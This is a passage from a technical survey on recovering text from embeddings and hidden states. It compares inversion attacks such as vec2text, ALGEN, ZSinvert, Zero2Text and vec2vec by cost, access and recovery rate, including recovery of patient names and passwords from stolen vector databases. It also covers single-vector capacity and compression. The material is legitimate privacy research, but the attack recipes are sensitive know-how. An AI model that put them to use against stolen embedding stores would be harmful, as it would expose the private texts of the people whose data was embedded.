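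The attack is inexpensive. Morris and colleagues estimated that embedding 5 million documents of 70 tokens each would cost $35 at OpenAI's 2023 prices, and their slowest model took about two days to train on four graphics processors. An attacker mainly needs to know which embedding model produced the stolen vectors, which is often easy to guess because many companies use the same few models.

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the main test on 1,000 passages and got 94%. They used the trained models that Morris and colleagues had released, so the result confirms that those models work as described, but not that another team could train equally good ones. With one candidate per round they got 59.1%, compared with 40.6% in the original paper's results table and 52.0% elsewhere in that paper. The one-candidate rate evidently depends a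 good deal on the sample or the version of the model.

Seputis and colleagues also found that the released attack on ada-002 did worse on shorter passages, which should be easier. Morris and colleagues had trained one attack model for passages of up to 128 tokens and another for passages of up to 32, but released only the first. It recovered 8.1% of the 81-token passages, in line with the original result, but only 4.8% of 32-token passages, compared with 60.9% for the unreleased model. Seputis and colleagues have no firm explanation for this. An attacker who doesn't know how long the stolen texts are may need to train several attack models, at least for some embedding models.

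Their scores on unfamiliar kinds of text were often lower than the original scores. For one collection of short texts, they got a BLEU score of 58, compared with 81 originally. They suspect that Morris and colleagues used versions with more training for some tests, and note that some of the original samples had as few as 90 texts.

### Attacks that need less access

An attacker using vec2text must train a new inverter and corrector on millions of texts for every embedding model, and must be able to query that model during the attack. Later methods drop one or more of these requirements.

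Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, reduced the amount of data. Their attacker picks an embedding model of his own and trains a generator to turn its embeddings back into text, using 150,000 public texts. This has nothing to do with the victim. The attacker then needs a small number of leaked pairs, each consisting of a text and the victim's embedding of it. He embeds the leaked texts with his own model and looks for a matrix $W$ that converts the victim's embeddings $E_V$ into his own, $E_A$. The best fit by least squares is

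$$W = (E_V^T E_V)^{-1} E_V^T E_A$$

Suppose the victim's embeddings of two leaked texts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the attacker's embeddings of the same texts are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The rows of $W$ are then the attacker's two vectors. A stolen embedding of (0.6, 0.8) converts to 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.8 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−0.28, 0.96), which the attacker's generator can turn into text.

Chen and colleagues measured recovery with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. With 1,000 leaked pairs, scores ranged from 38 to 46 out of 100 across six embedding models, including two from OpenAI. The conversion was accurate, but the generator scored only 54 even on the attacker's own embeddings, which need no conversion. A better generator would therefore probably help more than additional pairs.

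A single leaked pair reveals very little. The paper describes an attack with one pair as partially successful, with a ROUGE-L of about 10, but the same generator scored 7 on random vectors because ordinary sentences share words like "the" and "of".

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduces ZSinvert, which searches for each text from scratch and so needs no leaked pairs. A language model is prompted to tell a story and proposes 30 likely next tokens for each of 30 partial texts. The attacker embeds all the extended texts and keeps the 30 whose embeddings are closest to the target. Once this produces a whole text, the attacker prompts the language model to write something similar to the best result and searches again. A correction model then compares the results of several searches and predicts the original. The correction model needs training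 only once, on 400 documents, and then works for any embedding model.

On 32-token web passages, ZSinvert reached a token F1 between 50 and 60. Zhang and colleagues say it needs far fewer queries than vec2text, which is true for someone who wants to read a few embeddings. But each added token takes up to 900 queries, and every new text needs its own set of queries. Someone who has stolen a whole database may do better to train vec2text once and use it on every embedding.

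*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. A language model proposes tokens, as in ZSinvert, but the attacker scores most of the candidates with their own embedding model and a conversion matrix, as in ALGEN. The attacker sends only the most promising candidates to the victim's embedding model, then uses the returned embeddings to improve the matrix. This takes about 2,180 queries per text, most of them short, and requires no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings.

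Kim and colleagues report better scores for Zero2Text than for vec2text and ALGEN, but they gave vec2text only 1,000 training pairs instead of 5 million. ALGEN's leaked pairs came from a different source than the target texts, and its ROUGE-L dropped to around 15. The comparison is fair for an attacker who knows little about the stolen texts and can collect only a little data, but it is weak evidence about how Zero2Text compares with fully trained vec2text. Zero2Text's ROUGE-L was between 17 and 26, and the paper gives no exact-match rate.

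*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, also February 2026) describes a method that doesn't query the embedding model during the attack. It starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over eight passes, using the stolen embedding as a guide at every layer. The attacker still has to train a separate model on 2 million embedded texts for each embedding model. Xiao's web post gives a token accuracy of 81.3%, but Xiao now warns in the paper that this figure comes from the training data and may not hold for new texts. The highest exact-match rate in the paper is 13.1%. Xiao attributes the gap with vec2text to the lack of feedback, since the method never checks whether its output would produce the stolen embedding. This is consistent with what Morris and colleagues found when they removed feedback from their corrector.

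*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares reconstruction attacks by what the attacker needs, and reports that every attack it lists requires either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show how an attacker could extract some information from a stolen database without either. Their method, vec2vec, translates embeddings from an unknown model into the space of a model the attacker can run.

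This is possible because embedding models tend to place texts in similar arrangements. Two maps of the same country with no place names, one turned on its side, can be lined up by the pattern of the towns. Vec2vec does something similar with a million embeddings from each model, computed from different texts. It trains a network to produce translations that a second network cannot distinguish from real embeddings. The translations must also roughly preserve the distances between embeddings, and translating a vector into the other model's space and back must return the original vector.

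For Wikipedia-based texts like those used in training, the translated vector was closer to the correct embedding than to any of 8,191 others in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of models. For patient records, the range was 1% to 100%. Jha and colleagues conclude that the translations are good enough to classify documents and infer attributes, such as the topic of an email. Many companies would consider this a serious leak, even though it reveals much less than the full text would.

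| Method | Access to the victim's embedding model | Training data | Text length | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text | Queries in training and during the attack | 5 million texts with embeddings | 32 tokens | 92% exact |
| ALGEN | Leaked pairs only | 1,000 leaked pairs, 150,000 public texts | Sentences | ROUGE-L 38 to 46 |
| ZSinvert | Queries during the attack | 400 texts, once for all models | 32 tokens | Token F1 50 to 60 |
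| Zero2Text | About 2,180 queries per text | None | Up to 32 tokens | ROUGE-L 17 to 26 |
| Masked diffusion | Queries in training | 2 million texts with embeddings | 32 tokens | At most 13.1% exact |
| vec2vec | None | 1 million stolen embeddings without texts | 64 tokens | Topics and attributes |

The scores come from different texts and measures, so they can be compared only roughly. Attackers with little access can find out what a text is about, but so far only vec2text, which uses millions of training examples and repeated queries, has recovered most short texts word for word.

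### Commercial models and kinds of text

Most of these tests use web passages or Wikipedia. Elaasar and Lopes asked how much the kind of text affects reconstruction, and whether newer commercial models leak as much as older ones. They trained vec2text from scratch for GTR-base, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, using 8.8 million web passages. For the OpenAI model, training took about 61 hours on five GPUs. They then tried to reconstruct 800 texts of each of five kinds from their embeddings, each text 60 to 80 characters long.

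The general instructions are requests that people might give to a chatbot. The health-related ones come from the same collection and contain words like "symptom" or "vaccine". A language model wrote the paraphrases by rewording each general instruction. Each code snippet is a line or two of Python, JavaScript or SQL. The table shows the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces.

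| Kind of text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Code snippets | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

With 800 texts, sampling error could shift the 47.4% by about 3.5 points either way, which is too little to explain the gap between health questions and code. But Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once, so a second training run might change some of the smaller differences.

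The health texts are questions that anyone might ask, so the result does not show that medical records are especially easy to recover. Many of the questions follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of...", which the attack can complete without much help from the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that this repetition may explain part of the high score. They did not run the attack with the embedding removed or swapped for another, which would have shown how much of the text it could guess without the correct embedding.

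The results for the paraphrases also support this. The paraphrases ask for the same things as the general instructions, but all three exact-match rates were lower. One plausible reason is that the attack recovers the meaning and then produces the most common wording, which is less likely to match an original with unusual wording. Elaasar and Lopes caution that the rewording also changed the style and tokenization, so the comparison can't isolate a cause.

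Code has little redundancy of this kind, and a single wrong bracket counts as a failure. Morris and colleagues had already noticed that vec2text often gets brackets and dashes wrong, even though both are common in its training data. BERTScore was also much lower for code, between 47 and 68 out of 100, so punctuation errors probably don't explain the whole problem.

These figures are weak evidence that embeddings leak less than the 92% suggested. GTR-base is the only embedding model in both studies, and both tested it on Wikipedia text. Elaasar and Lopes recovered 9.0%, even though their texts were shorter, at roughly 15 to 20 tokens, and their matching rule was more lenient. Since the embedding model is the same, most of the gap must come from the attack. Their attack ran for at most five rounds and kept one candidate, compared with 50 rounds and eight candidates in the other study. It was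 also trained on web passages of up to 128 tokens, and the results of Seputis and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between training and test lengths can substantially reduce recovery.

Elaasar and Lopes say that their study is not a matched replication. Their results are better understood as what a quick, low-compute version of the attack achieves. A longer search could probably recover more than 47.4% of the health questions from text-embedding-3-small. The study also can't establish that OpenAI's model inherently leaks more information than Mistral's, because a different attack might rank them differently.

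### Names, numbers and meaning

When a reconstruction is exact, the names, numbers and word order are all correct. The question is what survives in the rest.

In the test on clinical notes, Morris and colleagues recovered the patient's full name in 89.2% of cases, though they reconstructed only 26% of the notes exactly. The inverter's first guess contained the full name in just 10.8% of cases, so most names appeared only during the corrections. The names were fake, inserted by other researchers into anonymized records, and the attack was trained only on Wikipedia. But each note was cut to 32 tokens, so a name made up a good part of the text. In a full-length record, the same vector would have to encode much more information besides the name.

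Other details of the notes were recovered less well. General medical words such as "arrived" and "transferred" were the easiest to recover, while precise descriptions, such as "hypoxic" or the time when a patient came off a ventilator, were the hardest. More generally, vec2text did better on words that were frequent in its training data. Słowikowski and Majewski found the reverse for hidden states, where the errors were mostly in words like "the" and rarely in names or digits. An attack on hidden states tests exact tokens one by one, which makes a rare word easy to distinguish, whereas an attack on an embedding has to guess the whole text at once, and a common word is usually the better guess.

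Chen and colleagues measured how well ALGEN recovers names and numbers, using software to pick them out of the original and reconstructed texts. For OpenAI embeddings, the F1 score was 34 out of 100 for organizations, 16 for places, 15 for plain numbers and 14 for dates. These are rough estimates, because the test had only 200 texts and some types of item must have been rare. Even so, an attacker with 1,000 leaked pairs would usually get a dose or a date wrong.

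Passwords are a harder test because grammar and context do not help predict them. Seputis and colleagues embedded 3,000 real passwords from a 2015 leak and attacked them with the released vec2text models. The attack on ada-002 recovered 36% of the weak passwords (such as "mafia4"), 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the strong ones. The attack on GTR-base recovered none. An embedding can therefore preserve a short string with no real meaning. However, the researchers embedded each password by itself, and a company's database is more likely to contain one in the middle of a message.

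Reconstructions often lose word order first. Against text-embedding-3-small, Zero2Text scored 34 out of 100 when Kim and colleagues counted matching single words, but 17 when they also counted pairs of neighbouring words. Zhang and colleagues evaluated ZSinvert with token F1, which ignores word order, because they consider order less important than meaning. That is reasonable for many texts, but a reconstruction that swaps who owes money to whom can still get a perfect token F1 score.

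Negation is a bigger problem for these measures. Suppose the original had said that Okafor asked the night nurse not to raise the morning dose to 50. A reconstruction that left out "not" would reverse the request but still score 95 out of 100 on token F1. None of the experiments in this section scored negation separately, so we can't tell how often reconstructions preserve it, except in the exact matches.

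Some reconstructions preserve the meaning of the original text, while others lose part of it. One passage in Zhang and colleagues' test said that patients who have a certain stomach operation may not require a second one, and the reconstruction kept this in different words. In a test across languages, Chen and colleagues embedded a French phrase about an organic compound that contains only carbon. The English reconstruction, "a chemical compound composed of carbon", gets the subject right but loses the point of the definition by omitting "only".

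A high rate of "leakage" does not necessarily mean accurate recovery. Zhang and colleagues ran ZSinvert on emails from the energy company Enron and used GPT-4 to judge whether each reconstruction leaked any information about the original. By this measure, 82% to 92% of the emails leaked, but revealing the topic was enough to count. In one email, the writer was printing something and was excited about a picture making money. The reconstruction included the picture, the money and the correct Florida county, but opened with congratulations that were not in the email.

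Fluent inventions are harder to spot because the wording doesn't reveal them. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the original describes BACnet, a protocol that heating and ventilation systems use to communicate. Zero2Text recovered the name and the purpose, but added that BACnet is the most widely used protocol in its industry, a claim that is not in the original.

An attacker who can query the embedding model can partly check a reconstruction by comparing its embedding with the stolen one. If the two match exactly, the text is almost certainly right, because Morris and colleagues found no sign of different texts sharing an embedding. A near match is less informative. In round 2 of the Nabo Gass example, the reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.99 but the wrong birthday and town, and the score doesn't show which words are wrong. Without access to the embedding model, the attacker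 can't make this comparison or tell which details came from the embedding and which the language model made up.

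## How recovery falls as more text is packed into fewer numbers

At best, Vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly, but a patient's record may run to a thousand tokens. A vector of fixed size can take only a limited number of values, so exact recovery must eventually fail as texts get longer.

### How much text could fit

In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector for each token has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, that makes 65,536 bits. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so it takes about 17 bits to specify one of them. If every token is equally likely, the longest text that one vector can specify is

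$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|} \approx \frac{4096 \times 16}{17} \approx 3855$$

tokens, where $d$ is the number of numbers in the vector, $b$ is the bits per number and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Beyond that length, as with GPT-2 prompts of more than about 790 tokens, some texts must share a vector.

Ordinary text is predictable, which raises the limit. If the decoder includes a language model, the vector only needs to supply what that model can't predict. A token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode. After "Okafor asked the night nurse to raise the morning", a model might give "dose" a probability of 1/2, so it takes 1 bit. The figure "50" might have a probability of 1/128 and take 7 bits. The surname has no text before it to predict it from, so it might need 15 bits or more.

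The text's cross-entropy under the model is the sum of the bits needed for each token. If a text averages 4 bits per token, 65,536 bits could specify about 16,400 tokens. Names, doses and dates take up a large share of the bits even when they are a small share of the words.

### Training one vector for each text

These limits assume that a model can use every bit. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues tested how much text a real model can regenerate from one vector. They made a separate memory vector for each text, keeping the model's weights fixed and adjusting the vector over up to 5,000 steps to make each token of the text more probable. This took up to 20 minutes per text on one GPU.

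The first test used 50 texts of each length, and a length counted as successful if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly. The texts came from old books, which the models may have seen in training, so a second test used fan fiction published after October 2024. The results were almost the same, which suggests that memorization of the books doesn't explain them. A third test used random words, which a language model can hardly predict.

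| Model | Numbers in the vector | Longest book text (tokens) | Longest random text (tokens) | Bits supplied, books | Bits supplied, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

The last two columns show how much the vector reduced the text's cross-entropy. For Llama-3.1-8B, a vector could hold only half as many tokens of random words as of text from books, but it reduced the cross-entropy by a similar number of bits. The vector's capacity is therefore better measured in bits than in tokens.

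Recovery becomes incomplete when a text needs more bits than this budget. Suppose a vector can supply 4,800 bits and a text needs 3 bits per token. A text of 1,500 tokens needs 4,500 bits, so the model can regenerate all of it. A text of 2,000 tokens needs 6,000 bits, which leaves 1,200 bits of uncertainty, or 0.6 bits per token. In every model that Kuratov and colleagues tested, texts below the budget were recovered in full, and for texts above it the vector removed a roughly constant amount of uncertainty.

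The 4,866 bits for Llama-3.1-8B are about 7% of the 65,536 bits in the vector. How much text a vector can hold depends heavily on the model that reads it. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B have vectors of the same width, but the Llama vector held about three times as many tokens from the books. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that better pretraining helps a model use its input vectors.

Calling this compression can be misleading, because a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers takes up about a quarter more disk space than the 1,568 tokens of text it replaces. Using the vector reduces only the number of positions the model has to process. Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 vectors were enough for Llama-3.2-1B to regenerate 7,168 tokens.

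### Regenerating the text without help

Kuratov and colleagues measured the 99% accuracy with teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens at every step, even if it predicted different ones. If the model wrongly predicts "The" as the first word of the Okafor sentence, it still receives "Okafor" before predicting the next word and can get the other eleven words right. Without teacher forcing, it continues from "The" and may write an entirely different sentence.

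*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with both teacher forcing and free generation. For 1,568-token texts on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy under teacher forcing was 99.96%, or less than one wrong token per text on average. When the model generated freely, average accuracy fell to 40%. Accuracy varied so much between texts that most must have been either almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong. The errors clustered at the first two tokens, where they most disrupt the rest of the text.

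Their own method starts with one token and adjusts the vector until the model generates that token correctly. It then adds the next token, continues from the same vector, and stops when it can no longer get every token right. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B freely regenerated an average of 1,438 tokens without error. The originally reported capacity was therefore about right, even though many of the original vectors would have failed in use.

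The measured capacity also depends on how well the search works. For Pythia-1.4B, Tarasov and colleagues reached 430 tokens, compared with 160 in the earlier experiment. Changing how they adjusted the vector raised the figure for another small model, SmolLM2-1.7B, from 335 to 957 tokens. So these numbers are best read as lower limits on what a vector can hold.

How much text can be recovered from a vector depends partly on the model that reads it. Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to their first few layers and briefly retrained them to repair the damage. With one layer, Qwen3-8B could regenerate 119 tokens, compared with 625 with eight layers and 774 with all 36.

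A vector that makes a model recite a text perfectly may be useless for other tasks. When Tarasov and colleagues placed such a vector before the original text, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, fell from 62% to 41%. Guessing would give 25%. On an exam that required written answers, models gave almost no valid ones. A random vector in the same place did little harm, so the damage came from what training had put into the vector.

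When the researchers stopped the model from attending to the vector in its early layers, its accuracy on HellaSwag recovered, but it could no longer recite the text. They conclude that the vector steers the model into producing certain words without representing the passage in a form it can use for other tasks. Perfect recovery of a text is therefore weak evidence about what the vector represents in the model.

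### Compressors that work in one pass

Optimizing a vector for every text is too slow for most uses, and it requires having the text already. A practical compressor is a network that reads any text and produces the vectors in one pass. Kuratov and colleagues put the limit for lossless compression by such networks at about ten tokens per vector, compared with over a thousand for their own method, which optimizes vectors for each text.

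Training a network to imitate the optimized vectors doesn't seem to work. *CoRoVA* (2025), a paper on code completion, describes an attempt that succeeded only on a set of vectors small enough for the network to memorize. Small changes to a vector often made the model produce completely different text. Kuratov and colleagues had found that vectors optimized for the same text from different random starting points were often no more alike than vectors for different texts, so a network has no single correct vector to learn for each text.

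Compressors that learn their own vectors have done better. In *Context Cascade Compression*, Liu and Qiu (2025) trained a small language model to turn a document into 32, 64 or 100 vectors, and a larger one to reconstruct the document from them. They compared this method with *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025), which turns a picture of the page into vectors and decodes the text from them. The tests used English documents of 600 to 1,300 tokens.

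*When Less is More* (2026) tested a wider range of compression on 256-token pieces of web text, using compressors with 0.6 billion to 90 billion parameters. It reports BLEU, a stricter measure than counting correct words.

| Tokens per vector | DeepSeek-OCR (precision, %) | Liu and Qiu (precision, %) | When Less is More (BLEU, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | | | 90 to 97 |
| About 10 | 96.5 | 99.7 | |
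| About 16 | 79.3 | 99.7 | 81 to 86 |
| About 20 | 59.1 | 98.4 | |
| About 39 | | 93.3 | |
| 64 | | | 17 to 33 |

Recovery in each column starts high and then falls quickly, but the drop begins at a different point for each method. Liu and Qiu compressed text well beyond tenfold with few errors. If their precision score counts tokens, 93.3% still means about 80 wrong tokens in a 1,250-token document.

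Recovery fell because the trained compressors didn't learn to use the full capacity of their vectors, not because they reached the counting limit. At 64 tokens per vector, each 256-token piece of web text had four vectors, while Kuratov and colleagues fit six times as much text into a single vector.

The two methods that Liu and Qiu compared also failed differently as the number of vectors was cut. Errors in their own system gathered towards the end of the document, while the optical method blurred the whole page evenly. Their system could also reproduce sentences with the words in scrambled order, which shows that it does more than guess likely text. However, these examples had only five or six tokens per vector, so they don't show whether it can still do this under heavy compression.

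When a compressor loses information, the decoder tends to fill the gap with something plausible. In examples from *When Less is More*, a "white strawberry" comes back as a red one, and a doctor calling a nurse becomes a nurse calling a doctor. To measure such errors, the researchers compressed passages containing deliberately false facts, such as Einstein being born in France, and asked questions about the reconstructed text.

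Larger compressors often did worse on these questions despite getting higher overlap scores (BLEU). At 16 tokens per vector, the 90-billion-parameter Llama compressor had a BLEU of 86 and preserved the altered facts in 65% of cases, while the 3-billion one had a BLEU of 81 and preserved them in 82%. An auditor who relied on BLEU would choose the less faithful compressor.

Some systems don't try to recover the wording. *LatentPress* (2026) trains a small network to turn long documents and chat histories into vectors that an unmodified language model reads directly. The model answered questions about the documents and chats at least as accurately from the vectors as from the text. This shows that the vectors contain the information needed to answer those questions, which may be much less than the full text.

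### What a model's final state lets a decoder recover

Compressors are trained to preserve their input. An ordinary language model learns to predict the next token, and most details of the earlier text matter little for that. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Benjamin Badger of IBM tested how much of a text a decoder can recover from the final layer's state at the last token.

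Badger froze a trained model, gave it 512 tokens of educational web text and passed its single final state to a new decoder, usually of the same size and design. The decoder learned to write out all 512 tokens. It had about 24 hours to train on one H100 GPU.

Some models were transformers with 512 numbers per state. The others were mixers with 1,024 numbers per state, which use fixed learned weights between positions instead of attention. For comparison, Badger also trained autoencoders, in which the encoder and decoder learn together to reproduce the input. The table shows the percentage of positions where the decoder wrote the right token.

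| Training of the model that produced the state | Mixer | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Predicting the next token | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Predicting the next token, then search | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Reproducing the input, read by a new decoder | 77.0 | 33.5 |
| Reproducing the input, read by its own decoder | 91.8 | 43.3 |

Decoders probably reach 4.7% by writing very common tokens everywhere, so training on next-token prediction barely changed what they could recover. The autoencoders show that vector size doesn't explain the low scores. Even the transformer's 512 numbers take up 8,192 bits at 16 bits each, while 512 tokens from Badger's small vocabulary need at most about 6,700 bits.

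The fourth row checks the method. A new decoder recovered less from each autoencoder than the decoder trained with it, so the test somewhat understates what a state contains. But the gap between 77% recovery from one kind of state and 5% from another still reflects a real difference between them.

Accuracy here also depends heavily on the length of the text. From 256 to 512 tokens, the transformer autoencoder's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 43.3%, and the mixer's fell from 99.6% to 91.8%. The transformer evidently reached its limit somewhere between the two lengths, while the mixer, which had twice as many numbers, had only begun to decline.

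Badger then tried larger models trained by other organizations on far more data. BERT, a model from 2018, learned to fill in missing words, while the other two learned to predict the next token. The table again shows the percentage of tokens recovered.

| Model and text | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large, web text | 40.2 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, web text | 34.8 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
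| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters, web text | 35.7 | 12.7 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| BERT large, mathematical text | 72.3 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 9.6 |

The percentages fall steeply as the text gets longer, but the decoder for Qwen3 recovered about five tokens more than guessing would at every length from 16 to 512, assuming guessing gets 4.7% right. This estimate is rough because these models use different vocabularies from Badger's own, but it suggests that the decoder could read a small, fixed amount of the text however much the model had seen. Mathematical text was easier to recover, as expected for text with more repetition.

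A determined attacker might do better than these results suggest. Badger's decoder had one attempt and could not run its guess through the model to compare the states, the step that accounts for most of vec2text's success. The score also counts a token only if it is in the right position, so a sentence recovered one place too late could score close to zero.

Changing the training objective largely removes the problem. Badger built models that turn each 256-token chunk of a text into one memory vector, which a decoder uses to predict later tokens. A model trained only to predict the next token scored 43.7% on a test of copying earlier text, barely above its 43.2% on ordinary prediction, because the memory vectors were contributing almost nothing.

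Badger then trained the model on both tasks together. Copying accuracy rose to 86.1%, while accuracy on ordinary prediction fell only to 42.1%. In this copying test, the decoder receives the correct earlier tokens and has to predict only the next one. The best combined model reached 52.6% when it had to work from the memory vectors alone.

### Absent, impractical to extract or readily decoded

Badger's results are compatible with the injectivity theorem, which guarantees that each prompt has a unique state but not that the prompt can be recovered from it in practice. A reconstruction may fail because the information is absent from the vector, as when two different texts produce exactly the same stored numbers, which can happen with very long texts or coarse rounding. It may also fail because the information is present but impractical to extract, which is probably the case for most of Badger's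 512-token passages.

An experimenter who has the original text can distinguish these cases without a decoder, by changing "night nurse" to "day nurse" and checking whether the stored vector changes. If it does, the vector contains something that separates the two sentences, even if a decoder fails to recover the difference. If the vector stays exactly the same, no decoder can determine from it which sentence was stored.

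Whether text can practically be decoded depends on the method and the computing power available. By repeatedly correcting its guesses, vec2text recovered most of the short passages it had first got wrong, so the embeddings must already have contained the information. Badger sets the limit at about a day of computing on one GPU, but says that what counts as feasible is a matter of judgement.

A model can also fail to make full use of information that is easy to decode. *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* (2026) tested models on questions about documents shown as images. They answered 92.4% correctly from the images and 94.8% from the text. When a model transcribed the image first and then answered from its own transcription, accuracy rose to 94.7%. This suggests that nearly all the information the questions required was recoverable from the image, but the model used it better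 as text.

### Longer passages, fewer dimensions and lower precision

The best evidence on how text length affects recovery from stored embeddings comes from the attacks by Morris and colleagues on OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. When text length increased from 32 to about 81 tokens, exact recovery fell from 60.9% to 8.0%, but token F1 fell only from 96 to 84.

Part of that contrast arises because a longer passage has more tokens to get wrong. If errors occur independently at each token, 60.9% exact recovery at 32 tokens implies an error rate of about 1.5% per token. The same rate would give 28% exact recovery at 81 tokens. Exact recovery of 8.0% at that length implies roughly double the error rate, about 3.1% per token. Under this assumption, the attack's accuracy per token fell much less than its exact-match rate.

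Seputis and colleagues tested the released attack on collections with a wider range of lengths.

| Collection | Average length (tokens) | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 16 | 95 | 99 |
| Tweets | 24 | 58 | 80 |
| Web passages | 72 | 58 | 85 |
| Wikipedia passages | 95 | 15 | 53 |
| News articles (Robust04) | 127 | 15 | 44 |
| News articles (TREC-News) | 128 | 8 | 36 |

The rows show only roughly how length affects recovery, because the kind of text also changes between them. The attack was trained on the web passages, which helps explain why it did as well on them as on much shorter tweets. At about 95 tokens, it recovered around half the words but almost none of the phrasing.

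In Zhang and colleagues' tests of ZSinvert, word overlap did not fall as passages grew from 16 to 128 tokens, with token F1 staying between 48 and 53. But longer texts have more common words that a reconstruction can match by chance. The similarity between the embeddings of the original and the reconstruction fell steadily from 0.81 to 0.73, which suggests that the reconstructions did get worse.

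There is less evidence on how the number of dimensions affects recovery. Elaasar and Lopes got their highest exact-match rates from the embedding model with the most dimensions, but the models also differ in training and design. On paraphrased instructions, text recovered from the 768-dimension GTR-base had a higher BLEU score than text recovered from the 1,024-dimension mistral-embed (24.4 against 13.8). Elaasar and Lopes did not test the effect of dimensions separately by shortening one model's embeddings and trying to recover text at each size.

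Such curves exist for search. Some embedding models learn to put the most useful information first, so users can delete the later numbers to save space. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) tested one of these models on finding code from descriptions. Cutting its embeddings from 768 numbers to 256 preserved 99.9% of the search quality, and cutting them to 32 preserved 83.9%. In *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026), two models kept 62.5% and 80.4% of their search quality when their embeddings were cut to 64 numbers.

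At 16 bits each, 32 numbers can specify at most about 30 arbitrary tokens. A vector with too little room for the wording of a long passage can still be useful for search, because search only has to tell a document apart from the others in the collection, which is much easier than recovering its text.

Lower precision appears to weaken vec2text more abruptly. Seputis and colleagues rounded embeddings to 8 bits per number and attacked them with the released models. On a collection of arguments, BLEU fell from 59 to 19, while search quality did not change. On Quora questions, BLEU fell only from 36 to 27. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) also reports that 8-bit rounding barely harms search, but that reducing each number to a single bit harms it significantly.

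Rounding to 8 bits probably makes the text harder to extract without removing it. An embedding of 768 numbers at 8 bits still has room for about 360 arbitrary tokens. The attack was trained on unrounded embeddings and relies on small differences between the target and each guess, which rounding disturbs. An attacker could retrain it on rounded embeddings or round the embedding of every guess to match, but Seputis and colleagues did not test this. Their result is good evidence that rounding protects against an attacker who uses the released tools unchanged, but weak evidence that it protects against one who adapts.

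Across these experiments, exact wording is usually lost before the general subject, but scores that measure similarity of meaning can exaggerate how much is left. In *When Less is More*, BERTScore was still 87 to 94 out of 100 at 64 tokens per vector, where BLEU had collapsed. Yet a mid-sized compressor's accuracy on questions about a passage's main topic fell from 82% at 16 tokens per vector to 41% at 64, about the same fall as for questions about details. The test accepted only answers in the original's exact words, so a correct paraphrase of the topic would have counted as wrong.

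## Models trained to describe activations in words

An auditor who reads a hidden state usually wants an answer in sentences, such as "the model suspects that the dose is wrong". The logit lens gives only single tokens, and inversion recovers the prompt. Because language models write sentences well, researchers have tried giving one an activation and asking it what the activation represents.

### Asking an unmodified model

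Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, showed how to get a model to describe hidden states in words without any training. They run a model on one prompt and copy a hidden state. They then run the model on a second prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", and partway through the run they replace the state at "X" with the copied one. The model then writes about whatever the copied state represents.

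The user can choose the second prompt and the layer, and can even use a different model to read the state. The logit lens is the special case where the copied state goes into the last layer. With a better prompt, the method can show how a model's interpretation of a name changes across layers. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues read the state at the last token of "Alexander the Great", early layers gave "Great Britain", later ones gave "the Great Depression", and still later ones gave Alexander.

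Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, used a similar method, with the activation standing in for a message that the model has to summarize. They noticed that the model tends to keep writing after it has run out of things to report. Having written "Mount Everest", it may add "is a popular tourist attraction" from general knowledge. SelfIE therefore scores each word $t_i$ by how much the activation $h$ raises its probability:

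$$\text{score}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

where $I$ is the prompt and $t_{<i}$ is the text so far. If "Everest" has a probability of 0.90 with the activation and 0.01 without it, its score is 0.89. If "tourist" has 0.30 with it and 0.28 without, its score is 0.02, and the word probably came from habit.

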